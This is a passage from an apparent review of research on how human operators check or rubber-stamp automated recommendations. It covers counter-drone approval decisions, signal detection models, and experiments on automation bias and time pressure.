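| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | Same as participant's | 47% | 60% |
| 2 | 1 | 2.3 | Same as participant's | 12% | 43% |
| 2 | 1 | 2.3 | Much lower | 73% | 85% |

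Predicted and measured shares have a correlation of 0.98 across the six conditions, but correlation shows only that the two rise and fall together. In the two conditions where a weak participant had a strong system with a matching threshold, the measured share was more than three times the predicted one. These conditions also most resemble what buyers of counter-drone software hope for.

The weak participants gave their own judgment too much weight. With the strong system, they reached a combined d′ of 2.0, below the system's own 2.3, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the coloured square. The error is closer to algorithm aversion than to automation bias. However, the participants had up to half a minute with each rectangle, only one task, and feedback after every answer. An operator under attack has none of these, so the experiments don't show that operators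 would make the same error.

The students also rated their own contribution in a questionnaire. The group averages of these ratings and of the measured shares had a correlation of 0.94. Weak participants, for example, rated their contribution at 4.3 out of 7 with the weak system and 2.5 with the strong one. Statistical analysis suggested that the ratings depended more on how good the participants thought the system was than on how much they had influenced the result. An operator who thinks the software is excellent may therefore feel uninvolved even while changing many of its decisions.

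### When approving everything is the cheapest policy

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied the model to an Israeli cheese factory. A sensor alerts the control room when a milk tank is empty, and the operator presses a button to flush the tank with detergent. The alert is correct 99.975 per cent of the time. Flushing a tank that still holds milk costs about 5,040 shekels, and leaving the control room to check a tank that turns out to be empty costs about 750.

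The operators estimated that their own guess about a tank was right nine times in ten. Even when the operator thinks the tank still holds milk, the alert is right 99.775 per cent of the time. Flushing then has an expected cost of about 11 shekels, and checking about 748. Checking would be the better choice only if a wrong flush cost some 440 times as much as a needless check, and a wrong flush costs less than seven times as much. The best operator therefore obeys every alert, which makes the operator's share zero.

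Douer and colleagues then told five employees about an accident in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined a tank of milk. The control-room operator among them thought the person in the story bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor thought that person was fully responsible, and the managers largely agreed. The researchers call this evidence anecdotal, but it suggests that an organization may train people to trust a system and then blame them when trusting it leads to an error.

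The supervisor still had a point. In the story, the shift manager had filled the tank half an hour earlier, and a full tank lasts about four hours. An alert so soon after filling is much more likely to be false than an average one, and a phone call would have revealed that the tank had just been filled. The calculation leaves this out because it treats the operator's guess as equally reliable every time. A counter-drone operator who knows that a friendly quadcopter is due back at that minute has the same kind of rare but strong evidence.

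### Two operators with similar records

The value of an approval step depends on how often the software is wrong, how well the operator spots its errors, and how serious each kind of error is. Suppose that 95 of 100 recommendations are right. Operator A approves all of them and makes 5 errors. Operator B rejects 3 of the 5 wrong ones but also rejects 4 per cent of the right ones, or 3.8 on average. Including the 2 wrong ones that B approves, B makes an average of 5.8 errors.

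If a wrong approval does k times as much harm as a wrong rejection, A's errors add up to 5k and B's to 2k + 3.8, so B is the better operator when k is above about 1.27. The value of k depends on the target. Shooting down one's own cheap quadcopter probably does less harm than letting an armed drone through, which favours A. If the object might be a helicopter with a crew, k could be in the hundreds, and B is clearly better.

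More accurate software makes B's caution harder to justify. If 99 per cent of recommendations are right, B rejects on average 0.6 wrong ones and almost 4 right ones in every 100, so k has to exceed 6.6 for that caution to be justified. If 99.9 per cent are right, k has to exceed about 67.

If the evidence follows bell curves, B's record also corresponds to a d′ of 2 for telling wrong recommendations from right ones. Operator C has the same d′ but needs stronger evidence to reject a recommendation, and uses the threshold that minimises total errors. Operator D rejects 6 per cent of recommendations at random.

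| Operator | Agreement rate | Wrong recommendations approved | Right recommendations rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A approves everything | 100% | 5 of 5 | 0 of 95 | 5 |
| B rejects on moderate evidence | 93.2% | 2 of 5 | 3.8 of 95 | 5.8 |
| C rejects on strong evidence | 97.8% | 3.4 of 5 | 0.6 of 95 | 4.0 |
| D rejects at random | 94% | 4.7 of 5 | 5.7 of 95 | 10.4 |

The agreement rate, the share of all recommendations that the operator approves, is above 93 per cent for all four operators. It hardly distinguishes B, who uses real judgment, from D, who uses none. The wrong-approval rate, the share of wrong recommendations that the operator approves, is 40 per cent for B and 94 per cent for D. D approves right and wrong recommendations at the same rate, which is characteristic of rubber-stamping.

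The wrong-approval rate alone isn't enough to judge an operator either. C approves more wrong recommendations than B but makes fewer errors in total. B's threshold would be best if a wrong approval were about four times as bad as a wrong rejection. Judging an operator requires both error rates and some view of how bad each kind of error is.

Ordinary logs contain little of this information. If 1 per cent of recommendations are wrong, 100 logged decisions include on average one case that bears on wrong approvals, and have a 37 per cent chance of including none. B would approve four wrong recommendations in a row about 2.6 per cent of the time, so telling A from B with reasonable confidence takes around four such cases, or about 400 decisions. Somebody must also establish which recommendations were wrong, which is difficult after the object has been destroyed. A unit can collect cases faster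 by inserting test recommendations that it knows to be wrong.

### Where counter-drone work breaks the assumptions

All of these calculations assume that the operator knows how often the software is wrong. An error rate measured on a desert test range may not hold over a town with more birds and radio traffic, and it may change with the next software update or when the enemy buys a different drone. The entropy measure has the same problem because it needs conditions to stay stable while the data accumulate. An operator who has the wrong error rate could trust the software too much or too little, and the models can't predict which.

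The models also assume that the operator has evidence separate from the software's. Douer and Meyer suggest that this could hold if, for example, the human used a picture while the software used electromagnetic readings. A counter-drone operator who looks only at the fused track is rereading the software's evidence. If a missing transponder reply led the software to mark a friendly quadcopter as hostile, an operator who sees "no reply" on the screen and agrees hasn't confirmed anything. Unless the operator opens the camera or calls the other unit, the gain from the approval step will be smaller than the models predict.

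The models leave out the time that checking takes. In the earlier example of five drones arriving together, the operator had about five seconds for each. If that is too short to open the camera, the operator's effective sensitivity may drop towards zero, and under the model the operator should then follow the software for that drone unless one kind of error is much worse than the other. Consent and veto mode also stop being equivalent when time is short, because in veto mode the system fires at drones the operator never reaches, and in consent mode it does not.

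These models also treat each decision as an independent choice between two actions on one object. Drones in a swarm are not independent, because identifying one as hostile gives the operator a lot of information about its neighbours. The formulas cannot represent an operator who agrees that a drone is hostile but rejects the recommended weapon.

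## Experiments on people given wrong recommendations

Experimenters can deliberately give people wrong recommendations and see whether they reject them. None of the experiments below used a counter-drone console. In some, people chose a weapon or a vehicle with help from software. In others, they distinguished friendly aircraft from enemy ones, which is the first of the three judgments in an approval. Most participants were students or members of the public, but a few studies tested cadets, pilots or air traffic controllers.

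### Choosing a unit or a missile

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) ran the experiment closest to weapon recommendation, in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*. Eighteen participants used a "sensor to shooter" simulation to pick the most dangerous enemy unit and a friendly unit to attack it. One kind of software only displayed the information needed for the choice. Three others ranked or proposed pairings of enemy and friendly units, much as counter-drone software matches a jammer or a gun to a track. The software was right 80 per cent of the time in one condition and 60 per cent in the other.

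When the software was right, participants decided faster than they did unaided. With all three kinds of pairing software, wrong recommendations reduced accuracy more than wrong information did if the software was right 80 per cent of the time. At 60 per cent, both kinds of error reduced accuracy, and wrong recommendations were not clearly worse.

A likely reason is that information leaves the last step to the person. Someone who has to compare the options may notice on the way that one of the distances looks odd, whereas someone who receives a finished pairing has no need to make the comparison. Eighteen people are too few to settle this, but the result fits a wider pattern. Automation bias tends to increase when an aid proposes a specific action instead of merely supporting the analysis, according to a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) summarise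 in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*

Cummings (2004) came to a similar view in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems*, drawing on a test of a simple mock-up for controllers of the Tactical Tomahawk, a US Navy cruise missile that can change targets in flight. When an urgent target appears, the controller has to decide which missile to divert to it. Participants who received a single recommended missile decided quickly, but when the recommendation was wrong they chose less accurately than participants whose software left more of the comparison to them. The direction of this result is more informative than its size, because a rough mock-up can't show how large the effect would be at a working console.

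Retargeting is quite similar to choosing an effector. Several missiles might reach the target, they differ in important ways, and the best one for this target may be needed for the next. But participants in both experiments already knew that the targets were hostile, so the worst mistake they could make was to use a weapon poorly.

### Telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan, on identifying aircraft. Participants learned to recognise an aircraft as their own country's or an adversary's by the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten more aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In the later, harder rounds, the picture completely hid one of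 the three features.

In each round, the participant answered first. Then either an algorithm or a human analyst offered an identification, and the participant could keep the first answer or change it. On average, one round in nine had no advice. The survey described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained for this task or as still being tested. The experimenters decided at random whether the advice was right, so about half of it was wrong under either description.

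Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn mainly studied how this varied with "AI background", their combined score for knowledge of, familiarity with and experience of using AI. The estimated chance of changing an answer on an algorithm's advice was 20 per cent for people with the lowest scores, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the highest. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. On this reading, complete beginners distrust the algorithm, people with slight knowledge trust it too much, and experts know when to doubt it.

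The curve is plausible, but it shows changed answers, which aren't necessarily mistakes. Half of the advice was right, and a participant who moved from a wrong answer to a right one counts the same as one who did the reverse. The top of the curve is also based on only 25 of about 9,000 participants, those who answered both quiz questions on AI correctly. The factors in the basic statistical model together explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in who changed an answer and when.

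A bigger difficulty is that most participants had almost no judgment of their own for the algorithm to override. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, participants identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of 5 correctly, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing. It was sensible for people who could barely tell the two kinds of aircraft apart to take the advice after reading that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training". The advice was no better than chance, but participants had little means of finding that out.

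### The West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They had invited all 529 students on a compulsory international relations course, offering a small amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets were much better at the task, correctly identifying 77 per cent of aircraft in practice, against 52 per cent for the civilians.

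The researchers limited the main comparison to the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against the picture, and to advice from an algorithm.

| Measure | Cadets | Matched civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Advice wrong, participant changed to the wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Advice right, participant did not change answer | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
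| Chance of changing to the wrong answer when the advice was wrong, adjusted by a statistical model | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The rates in the last row are about twice those in the second because the model used only the 870 trials with wrong advice and complete data. The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent in the second row are shares of all the analysed trials, including those with right advice. If about half of the cadets' 516 trials had wrong advice, their 20 mistakes give a rate of about 7.8 per cent, and the same calculation for the civilians gives 18.0 per cent. The model's adjustments for age, sex, practice score, and attitudes to and background in AI therefore make little difference. The higher rates are more useful for approval decisions because they describe what people did when the advice was wrong.

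The gap between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance. The model's 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the civilians, do not overlap.

The third row needs more caution because it seems to include people who agreed with the advice. Kahn and colleagues treat all its trials as rejections of right advice, which they call algorithm aversion, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. With five easier rounds each, and an algorithm advising in four of the nine conditions, 702 civilians should produce about 1,560 trials and 236 cadets about 524. These are nearly the totals analysed, so the researchers seem to have included every trial with an algorithm's advice, whether or not the advice contradicted the first answer. Someone who identified the aircraft correctly and then received the same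 answer from the algorithm had no reason to change it, yet would be counted as having rejected right advice.

If that is so, the near-identical 44 and 45 per cent are very weak evidence about distrust. About half of the advice was right, so the figure could hardly have been above 50 per cent. Kahn and colleagues caution that people may have kept an answer out of confidence in it rather than distrust of the algorithm. A fair measure of aversion would count only the trials in which the first answer was wrong and the algorithm offered the right one.

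### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and teaching about AI made the cadets more careful, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets might also have been better at recognising aircraft, although the difference between the groups remained after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores. The model can't adjust for every difference, however. All the cadets were at one American institution, while the civilians came from nine countries and had answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The researchers argue that the dates matter little because the aircraft task is the same in any year, but people's expectations of an algorithm may have changed.

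The cadets were also more sceptical than the civilians that AI is on balance more accurate than humans. More cadets disagreed than agreed with that claim, by about 7 percentage points, while more civilians agreed than disagreed, by about 27 points.

The cadets' response to the description of the adviser is harder to interpret. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing, while the civilians changed theirs about equally often in both. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that cadets match their trust to the evidence. Attention to test records is a good habit in an officer, but in this experiment the two advisers were wrong equally often, so the description was no guide to accuracy. A manufacturer's perfect record on a test range could mislead a crew in the same way.

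### Answering before the advice appears

In both aircraft studies, participants gave an answer before they saw any advice. A counter-drone operator usually sees the recommendation first or together with the track, so the studies are probably a poor guide to how often an operator would approve a wrong recommendation.

Changing an answer means admitting a mistake, if only to a computer, so some people will keep a first answer that they would never have chosen if the advice had come first. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak form of automation bias, in which people follow the aid without consulting evidence that contradicts it, from a strong form, in which they know of the evidence and follow the aid anyway. The aircraft studies could detect the strong form but largely prevented the weak one, because answering first forced everybody to look at the aircraft. On a console the weak form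 may be the greater danger, because an operator can approve an attack without opening the camera picture.

Who goes wrong may also depend on how easily people can reach the contrary evidence. Skitka and colleagues, whose experiments around 2000 shaped much of this research, found in one study that a belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted obedience to wrong advice, even though the contradicting data were easy to see. They thought that attention and effort matter more than belief when the data are harder to get, according to Jovchevski and colleagues. The participants had the aircraft picture directly in front of them, but the information that would save a friendly quadcopter may not be on the screen at all.

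Finally, the studies count only changes of answer. If a cadet mistakes a friendly aircraft for an enemy one and the algorithm then makes the same mistake, the cadet keeps the answer and the analysis records no automation bias. At a console, this operator would have approved an attack on a friendly aircraft. If the cadets' first answers were as accurate as their practice answers, 23 per cent of them were wrong. Adding the 8 per cent who changed to a wrong answer gives a wrong-approval rate of about 31 per cent. For the civilians, the same sum gives about 66 per cent. These figures are rough because the real rounds had a time limit and the practice rounds did not. Most of the mistakes they include would have happened without any algorithm, but they show that wrong approvals can be common even when automation bias is rare. An operator who is poor at identifying objects can't be much of a check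 on the software, even if he or she thinks independently.

### Reliable aids and how closely people check them

In 1992 Mosier and colleagues gave pilots in a flight simulator signs of an engine fire and an automated checklist that advised shutting down the wrong engine. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, 75 per cent of these pilots followed the advice although other cockpit indicators contradicted it. Among pilots using a traditional checklist, 25 per cent shut down the wrong engine.

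The comparison with the traditional checklist makes the study especially useful. A quarter of the pilots made the mistake without automated advice, so the automation accounts for only 50 of the 75 percentage points. The pilots were also professionals doing something close to their real work, and shutting down a good engine is a serious act. But the study is more than thirty years old, from a time when automated checklists were new. It tested a single dramatic error, and it didn't test what the same pilots would have done after the system had misled them a few times.

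People who have seen an aid fail seem to check it more than people who have mostly seen it succeed. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. This fits with Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman's finding that wrong pairings were particularly harmful at 80 per cent reliability.

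An experiment with uncrewed vehicles shows the same effect from one decision to the next. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports on 131 undergraduates who each chose between two vehicles for 200 missions. They weighed each vehicle's arrival time, risk of discovery and fuel use, and allowed for conditions such as rain along the route. A program recommended one vehicle as Plan A, and the student had 25 seconds to accept it or choose Plan B. The program was wrong in a quarter of the missions because it had overlooked a relevant condition or miscalculated its effect. The students knew it was only reasonably reliable, and they learned after every mission whether it had been right.

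For about half of the students, the program also stated whether it was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which the training defined as 90 and 60 per cent. Students accepted more recommendations, both right and wrong, when the program stated high confidence. The stated confidence changed how readily they overruled the program, but it did not measurably change their ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones (the d′ of signal detection theory). Over all 200 missions, students who saw the confidence ratings did no better than students who didn't.

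Much of the drop in rejections that might be called overtrust is what a careful person should do when the program is more accurate. Suppose a student can tell wrong recommendations from right ones with a d′ of 1.5 and considers approving a wrong one as bad as rejecting a right one. If the program is right 60 per cent of the time, the student does best by rejecting about 68 per cent of the wrong recommendations. If it is right 90 per cent of the time, the student does best by rejecting only about 24 per cent of them, because most of the recommendations that look doubtful are right. The student still approves fewer wrong recommendations with the better program, roughly 8 in every 100 recommendations instead of 13, because it makes fewer errors.

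An experiment that reports only how often participants approve wrong recommendations can't distinguish sensible trust from excessive trust. To do that, it would have to compare their decisions with the best possible policy, as Douer and Meyer did in their experiment with rectangles.

Extra information doesn't always get people to check recommendations again. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes an earlier experiment with the same kind of task. Showing students more of the program's reasoning helped them reject wrong advice when the program was less reliable, but not when it was more reliable. Once the students trusted the program, they may not have examined the extra information closely enough.

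### False alarms and misses

Two aids that are wrong equally often can lead their users to make different mistakes. One may warn of dangers that don't exist, while the other misses real ones. The aircraft studies couldn't examine misses because participants always had to classify the aircraft in front of them and had no chance to correct an aid that gave no warning.

Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, gave 68 participants a simulated task in which an imperfect aid warned of drone collisions. They measured compliance, which means acting when the aid gives a warning, and reliance, which means carrying on as normal when it doesn't. Participants complied more when the aid was prone to misses and relied on it more when it was prone to false alarms. Jackson and colleagues made the two kinds of error equally noticeable because earlier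 researchers couldn't tell whether people were reacting to the kind of error or to how conspicuous it was. Both kinds of error reduced trust by a similar amount.

The pattern makes sense because a warning from an aid that rarely warns is probably real, but the absence of a warning is weak evidence that nothing is there. The opposite is true of an aid that warns constantly. For counter-drone software, this suggests that the makers' choice of threshold influences which errors operators make. If the software flags almost everything that flies, operators may come to doubt its recommendations, including the right ones, while assuming that anything it hasn't flagged is harmless. If it flags only near-certain drones, they may approve almost every recommendation and occasionally make a commission error, but they have more reason to keep watching the rest of the sky.

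A trust questionnaire is also a poor test of an operator, because participants whose trust had fallen by similar amounts went on to behave in opposite ways. A crew's rating of its software out of ten wouldn't show whether the crew was more likely to shoot a friendly drone or to overlook a hostile one.

*Effects of Imperfect Automation Support* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2007) reports a comparable experiment in which air traffic controllers used an aid that detected conflicts, meaning aircraft on course to pass too close to one another. With a reliable aid, the controllers found conflicts better and sooner than they did by hand. With an imperfect one, their performance fell significantly, and it was marginally worse when the aid tended to miss conflicts than when it tended to raise false alarms. The controllers also felt more confident about working without the aid when it was imperfect, which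 suggests that they had noticed its failures, though this did not prevent the drop in performance.

This is a reason for caution about settings that limit alerts, because an operator can reject a false alarm but won't see a drone the software misses.

### From students and cadets to trained crews

Experiments with students or members of the public can't show how often a trained crew would approve wrong recommendations. The differences are too large, and some would raise the rate while others would lower it.

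Skill is the clearest difference between crews and the survey respondents. A crew that has spent months looking at drones through a camera should have much better evidence of its own than a respondent who scored 2.65 out of 5. The cadets' lower rate of following wrong advice is consistent with this, although the study can't show that skill was the cause. The cadets also differed greatly from crew members. They were students with basic military training, answering a survey that took a median of 12 minutes.

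The studies of professionals suggest that training reduces the problem without removing it. Pilots shut down the wrong engine, and controllers did worse with an imperfect aid. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, though the less experienced were more likely to follow the suggestions. But Mosier and colleagues found in a later study that experienced pilots were more prone than inexperienced ones to omission errors, such as failing to correct a drift in altitude because no alert had sounded. Years of watching a system work may teach people to assume that nothing is wrong when it gives no alert. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, likewise concludes from an aviation case study that system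 interfaces contribute to automation bias "even with highly trained users such as pilots".

Higher stakes could make operators either more or less likely to check a recommendation. Participants in the aircraft surveys lost nothing by being wrong, and the students choosing vehicles could earn at most 30 Australian dollars for performing well. A crew member who might kill a colleague has a much stronger reason to check, but one who might let an armed drone into a barracks has an equally strong reason to approve at once. Experiments in which neither mistake has serious consequences can't show which danger would affect behaviour more.

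The experiments also made errors far more common than a buyer would accept. The advice was wrong about half the time in the aircraft studies, a quarter of the time in the vehicle study, and 20 or 40 per cent of the time in the pairing study. If people check less when errors are rare, crews using better software could approve a larger share of its wrong recommendations than these participants did. Experimenters make errors common because rare errors would give them too few cases to study, as ordinary logs do.

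Feedback also differs, which affects whether crews can learn how far to trust their software. The students in the vehicle study found out after every mission who had been right. A crew that shoots down an object may recover only fragments, and a crew that fails to stop a drone may not know which step went wrong.

Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this second problem with a naval game. Each of 26 video game players commanded five aircraft and received advice from two AI programs, one on how many aircraft to keep for defence and the other on how many to send to attack. Players had 30 seconds for each decision and received a final score at the end of a game that could last seven minutes. They changed their strategy more after a bad result than after a good one, but they often blamed the wrong program and revised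 decisions that had little to do with the failure. The sample is small, and the players faced an easier problem than an air defence crew does, but a crew could make the same mistake. If the software labels a drone steered through a fibre-optic cable as radio-controlled and recommends a jammer, the crew sees the jammer fail. It may begin to reject jammers against drones that they would have stopped, and keep accepting the software's classifications even though a wrong one caused the failure.

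## Experiments on time pressure and workload

A counter-drone operator may have 25 seconds to judge a single drone, but only 5 seconds per drone if five arrive together. An operator who has no time to check a recommendation can accept it or rely on a first impression, and the two responses lead to different mistakes. Experiments that vary how long people have to decide with an automated aid have produced conflicting results.

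### Whether people follow advice more when rushed

People short of time are usually expected to rely more on automation to cope with the extra workload. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues applied this hypothesis to planners matching missiles to missions in *Effects of Time Pressure*. Rice, Keller and colleagues found support for it in a simulated drone mission in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009). Participants who looked for targets under time pressure were more likely to depend on an automated aid than those who had more time to evaluate its recommendations. Greater dependence improved results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. Rice's group had reported the same tendency in *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008).

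In a related study by Rice and Keller, operators with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone, according to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*. Under time pressure, they complied with the aid and did as well as it or better. The time pressure seems to have reduced their algorithm aversion, which is useful only if the aid is trustworthy.

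In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) had participants search X-ray images of luggage, with 9 or 4.5 seconds per image, either alone or with an aid of high or low reliability. Having less time never improved overall results, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

Later researchers have cited these luggage experiments for opposite conclusions. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites them as evidence that people rely less on automation when time is critical. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) cites them as evidence of overreliance, because participants agreed with many incorrect recommendations. Rieger and Manzey's abstract reports how accurate people were, which can't settle the disagreement because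 a rushed person may do worse either by following incorrect advice or by ignoring correct advice.

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, examined reliance more directly by recording how much of each image people inspected. Their 45 novices could see only a small part of each bag at a time and moved this window with the mouse. An aid that was right 85 per cent of the time gave its verdict before the image appeared. People with 10 seconds per bag were right 90.4 per cent of the time, and people with 5 seconds were right 83.7 per cent of the time. The researchers found no evidence that the group with less time relied on the aid more.

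On a measure much like d′, the group with 10 seconds scored 2.81, slightly better than the aid's 2.59, and had little to gain from the aid. The group with 5 seconds scored 1.96. Under the models described earlier, people whose own judgment has fallen below the software's should give the software more weight, so the rushed group probably should have done so.

In Hua, Hancock and Carragher's *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025), 129 people saw two faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and judged whether they showed the same person. They then saw the answer of a facial recognition system that they knew to be right 92.3 per cent of the time, and could then change their answer. They did so in 17.7 per cent of trials after a 2-second look and in 14.8 per cent after a 10-second look. The reported averages imply that their first answers were right about 63 per cent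 of the time after 2 seconds and 68 per cent after 10, so they had more mistakes to correct when rushed.

It is less clear whether participants also accepted more of the system's errors when they had less time. On trials where the system was wrong, seeing its answer reduced participants' accuracy by 44 per cent after a 2-second look and by 31 per cent after a 10-second look. Hua and colleagues could not rule out that this difference was due to chance, because the system made only two errors at each time limit.

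The experiment by Rosbach and colleagues has the advantage of using professionals. They asked 28 people who work in pathology to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI program's estimate on the screen. A 10-second countdown ran for half of the images. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the program's figure had a weight of 0.48 with the countdown and 0.41 without it. Yet the program's wrong advice reversed a correct judgment equally often, in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without. (A judgment was correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent, the threshold for a DNA test.)

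In those 19 cases, the final estimates were off by 28 percentage points on average with the countdown and by 19 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe but not more frequent. With so few cases and errors that varied so widely, the difference in severity could easily be due to chance. People also would not repeat an estimate exactly after two weeks, so some reversals might have happened without the program. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) gives nearly the same reliance figures, apparently from the same experiment, so it is not a second confirmation. It also reports that participants felt almost exactly as confident with the countdown as without it (3.63 against 3.65 out of 5).

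In the experiment closest to an operator's task, Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject the vehicle a program recommended for each mission. According to a summary by Salatino and colleagues, participants with 12 seconds used the advice less accurately, felt a higher workload and recognised fewer of the program's errors. Showing more of the program's reasoning helped at both time limits but did not make up for the lost time.

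### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in how long people had, and in whether they saw the advice before or after looking for themselves.

| Task | Time allowed | When the advice appeared | Effect of less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luggage (Rieger and Manzey's first experiment) | 9 or 4.5 s | Before own look | Less accurate, with or without the aid |
| Luggage (their second experiment) | 9 or 4.5 s | After own look | Less accurate only without the aid |
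| Luggage seen through a window | 10 or 5 s | Before own look | Less accurate, no sign of more reliance |
| Faces | 10, 5 or 2 s | After own answer | More switching to the aid's answer |
| Tumour cells | No limit or 10 s | With the image | More weight on the AI, as many reversals |
| Vehicles | 25 or 12 s | With the options | Fewer of the aid's errors recognised |

A time limit should matter most when it is shorter than the time the check takes. Hua and colleagues report that people with no limit usually need 5 or 6 seconds to compare two faces, so a 2-second limit cuts the comparison short and a 10-second limit does not. In the luggage experiment with the window, participants who answered correctly took 2.8 seconds on average when the bag held a weapon and 5.3 seconds when it did not. A 5-second limit therefore interrupts mostly people who are about to conclude that the bag holds no weapon,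 and the rushed group did inspect less of the harmless bags.

An operator's check is asymmetric in the same way. An operator who sees a friendly marking on the camera picture can quickly reject the recommendation, but confirming that nothing contradicts it means looking at everything. Rushed operators may therefore skip the most checks when they are about to approve.

Rieger and colleagues suggest that their results differ from Rice's partly because the earlier experiments allowed much less time, which may have forced participants to depend on the aid. Their task was also easy enough that people did better alone (88.3 per cent) than with the aid (86.3 per cent), so they lost little by ignoring it.

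Whether advice comes before or after a person's own assessment seems to matter too. Rieger and Manzey conclude that an aid reduces the harm from time pressure only if its advice comes after. However, they base this on a comparison between two separate experiments, and advice that comes second does not always help. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 online workers whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each worker answered, saw an AI verdict that was wrong half the time, and could then change the answer. In one condition, workers earned a bonus for a correct answer only if they gave it within 30 seconds.

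Some of the workers also saw a paragraph in which ChatGPT justified the verdict, whether it was right or wrong. Under the time limit, these workers corrected fewer of their own mistakes when the advice was right and gave up more of their own correct answers when it was wrong. A single figure for "reliance" would hide this, because accepting less good advice and accepting more bad advice partly cancel out.

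That pattern is consistent with haste making people less discriminating, without making them more or less trusting in general. *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (2023) describes how stress and competing tasks shift people from deliberate to intuitive decisions about automation. Intuition can favour the aid or the person's first impression, probably depending largely on how confident the person is. In the face experiment, people switched to the system's wrong answer 33 per cent of the time when they had called their first answer a guess, and 6.7 per cent of the time when they had been definite. When the advice comes first, it may become the first impression. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues in which people predicting students' results with AI help stayed closer to the AI's figure when time was short.

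This is discouraging for a console that displays the recommendation along with the track, because a short look leaves the operator unsure.

### Workload and long watches

A countdown limits the time for one decision, but the operator's workload from other tasks can prevent a check even when there is enough time to make one for a particular drone. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that their countdown imperfectly models a hospital, where the pressure comes from the number of cases waiting.

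Most research links automation bias to multitasking, but people with only one task also show it, which suggests that the difficulty of verifying the advice is a separate cause. Extra duties still worsen the bias. *UAV Reliability and Time Pressure Effects on Performance and Workload* (Liu et al., 2017) cites research in which time pressure raised drone operators' workload and so lowered their performance, particularly in tasks that were already stressful, such as finding targets.

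In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked where participants looked as they flew a simulated drone and watched the ground while an aid monitored the aircraft's systems. The aid was always right for one group. For two others it was right 60 per cent of the time, and its errors were mainly false alarms in one group and misses in the other. The results fitted the distinction between compliance and reliance that Jackson and colleagues used in their study of collision warnings, so the distinction seems to hold under a heavy workload too.

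Air defence crews also spend long periods with nothing to do. Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, describe the argument that automation turns an operator from a controller into a supervisor, which makes lapses of attention more likely however good the display is. They cite a simulated target search in which people became worse at detecting threat warnings over 32 minutes, and a watch at a base lasts many times longer.

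Such lapses probably hurt a counter-drone crew less at the start of a raid than this suggests, because the software will sound the alarm. The bigger problem may be that the operator knows too little about the situation when it sounds. An operator whose attention has drifted for three hours may not remember that a friendly quadcopter left 20 minutes ago, and will then have to find this out during the seconds meant for judging the recommendation. The study of threat warnings measured whether people noticed them, so it can't show how well a bored operator judges a recommendation.

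### Not checking and being unable to check

Haduong and Smith's participants took about 30 seconds per review without a time limit and about 20 seconds under the 30-second limit. They left a third of the allowed time unused, and Haduong and Smith attribute the drop in performance to rushing. A time limit can therefore discourage checks that people have time to make, so a log that records approval after two seconds doesn't show whether the operator had time to look.

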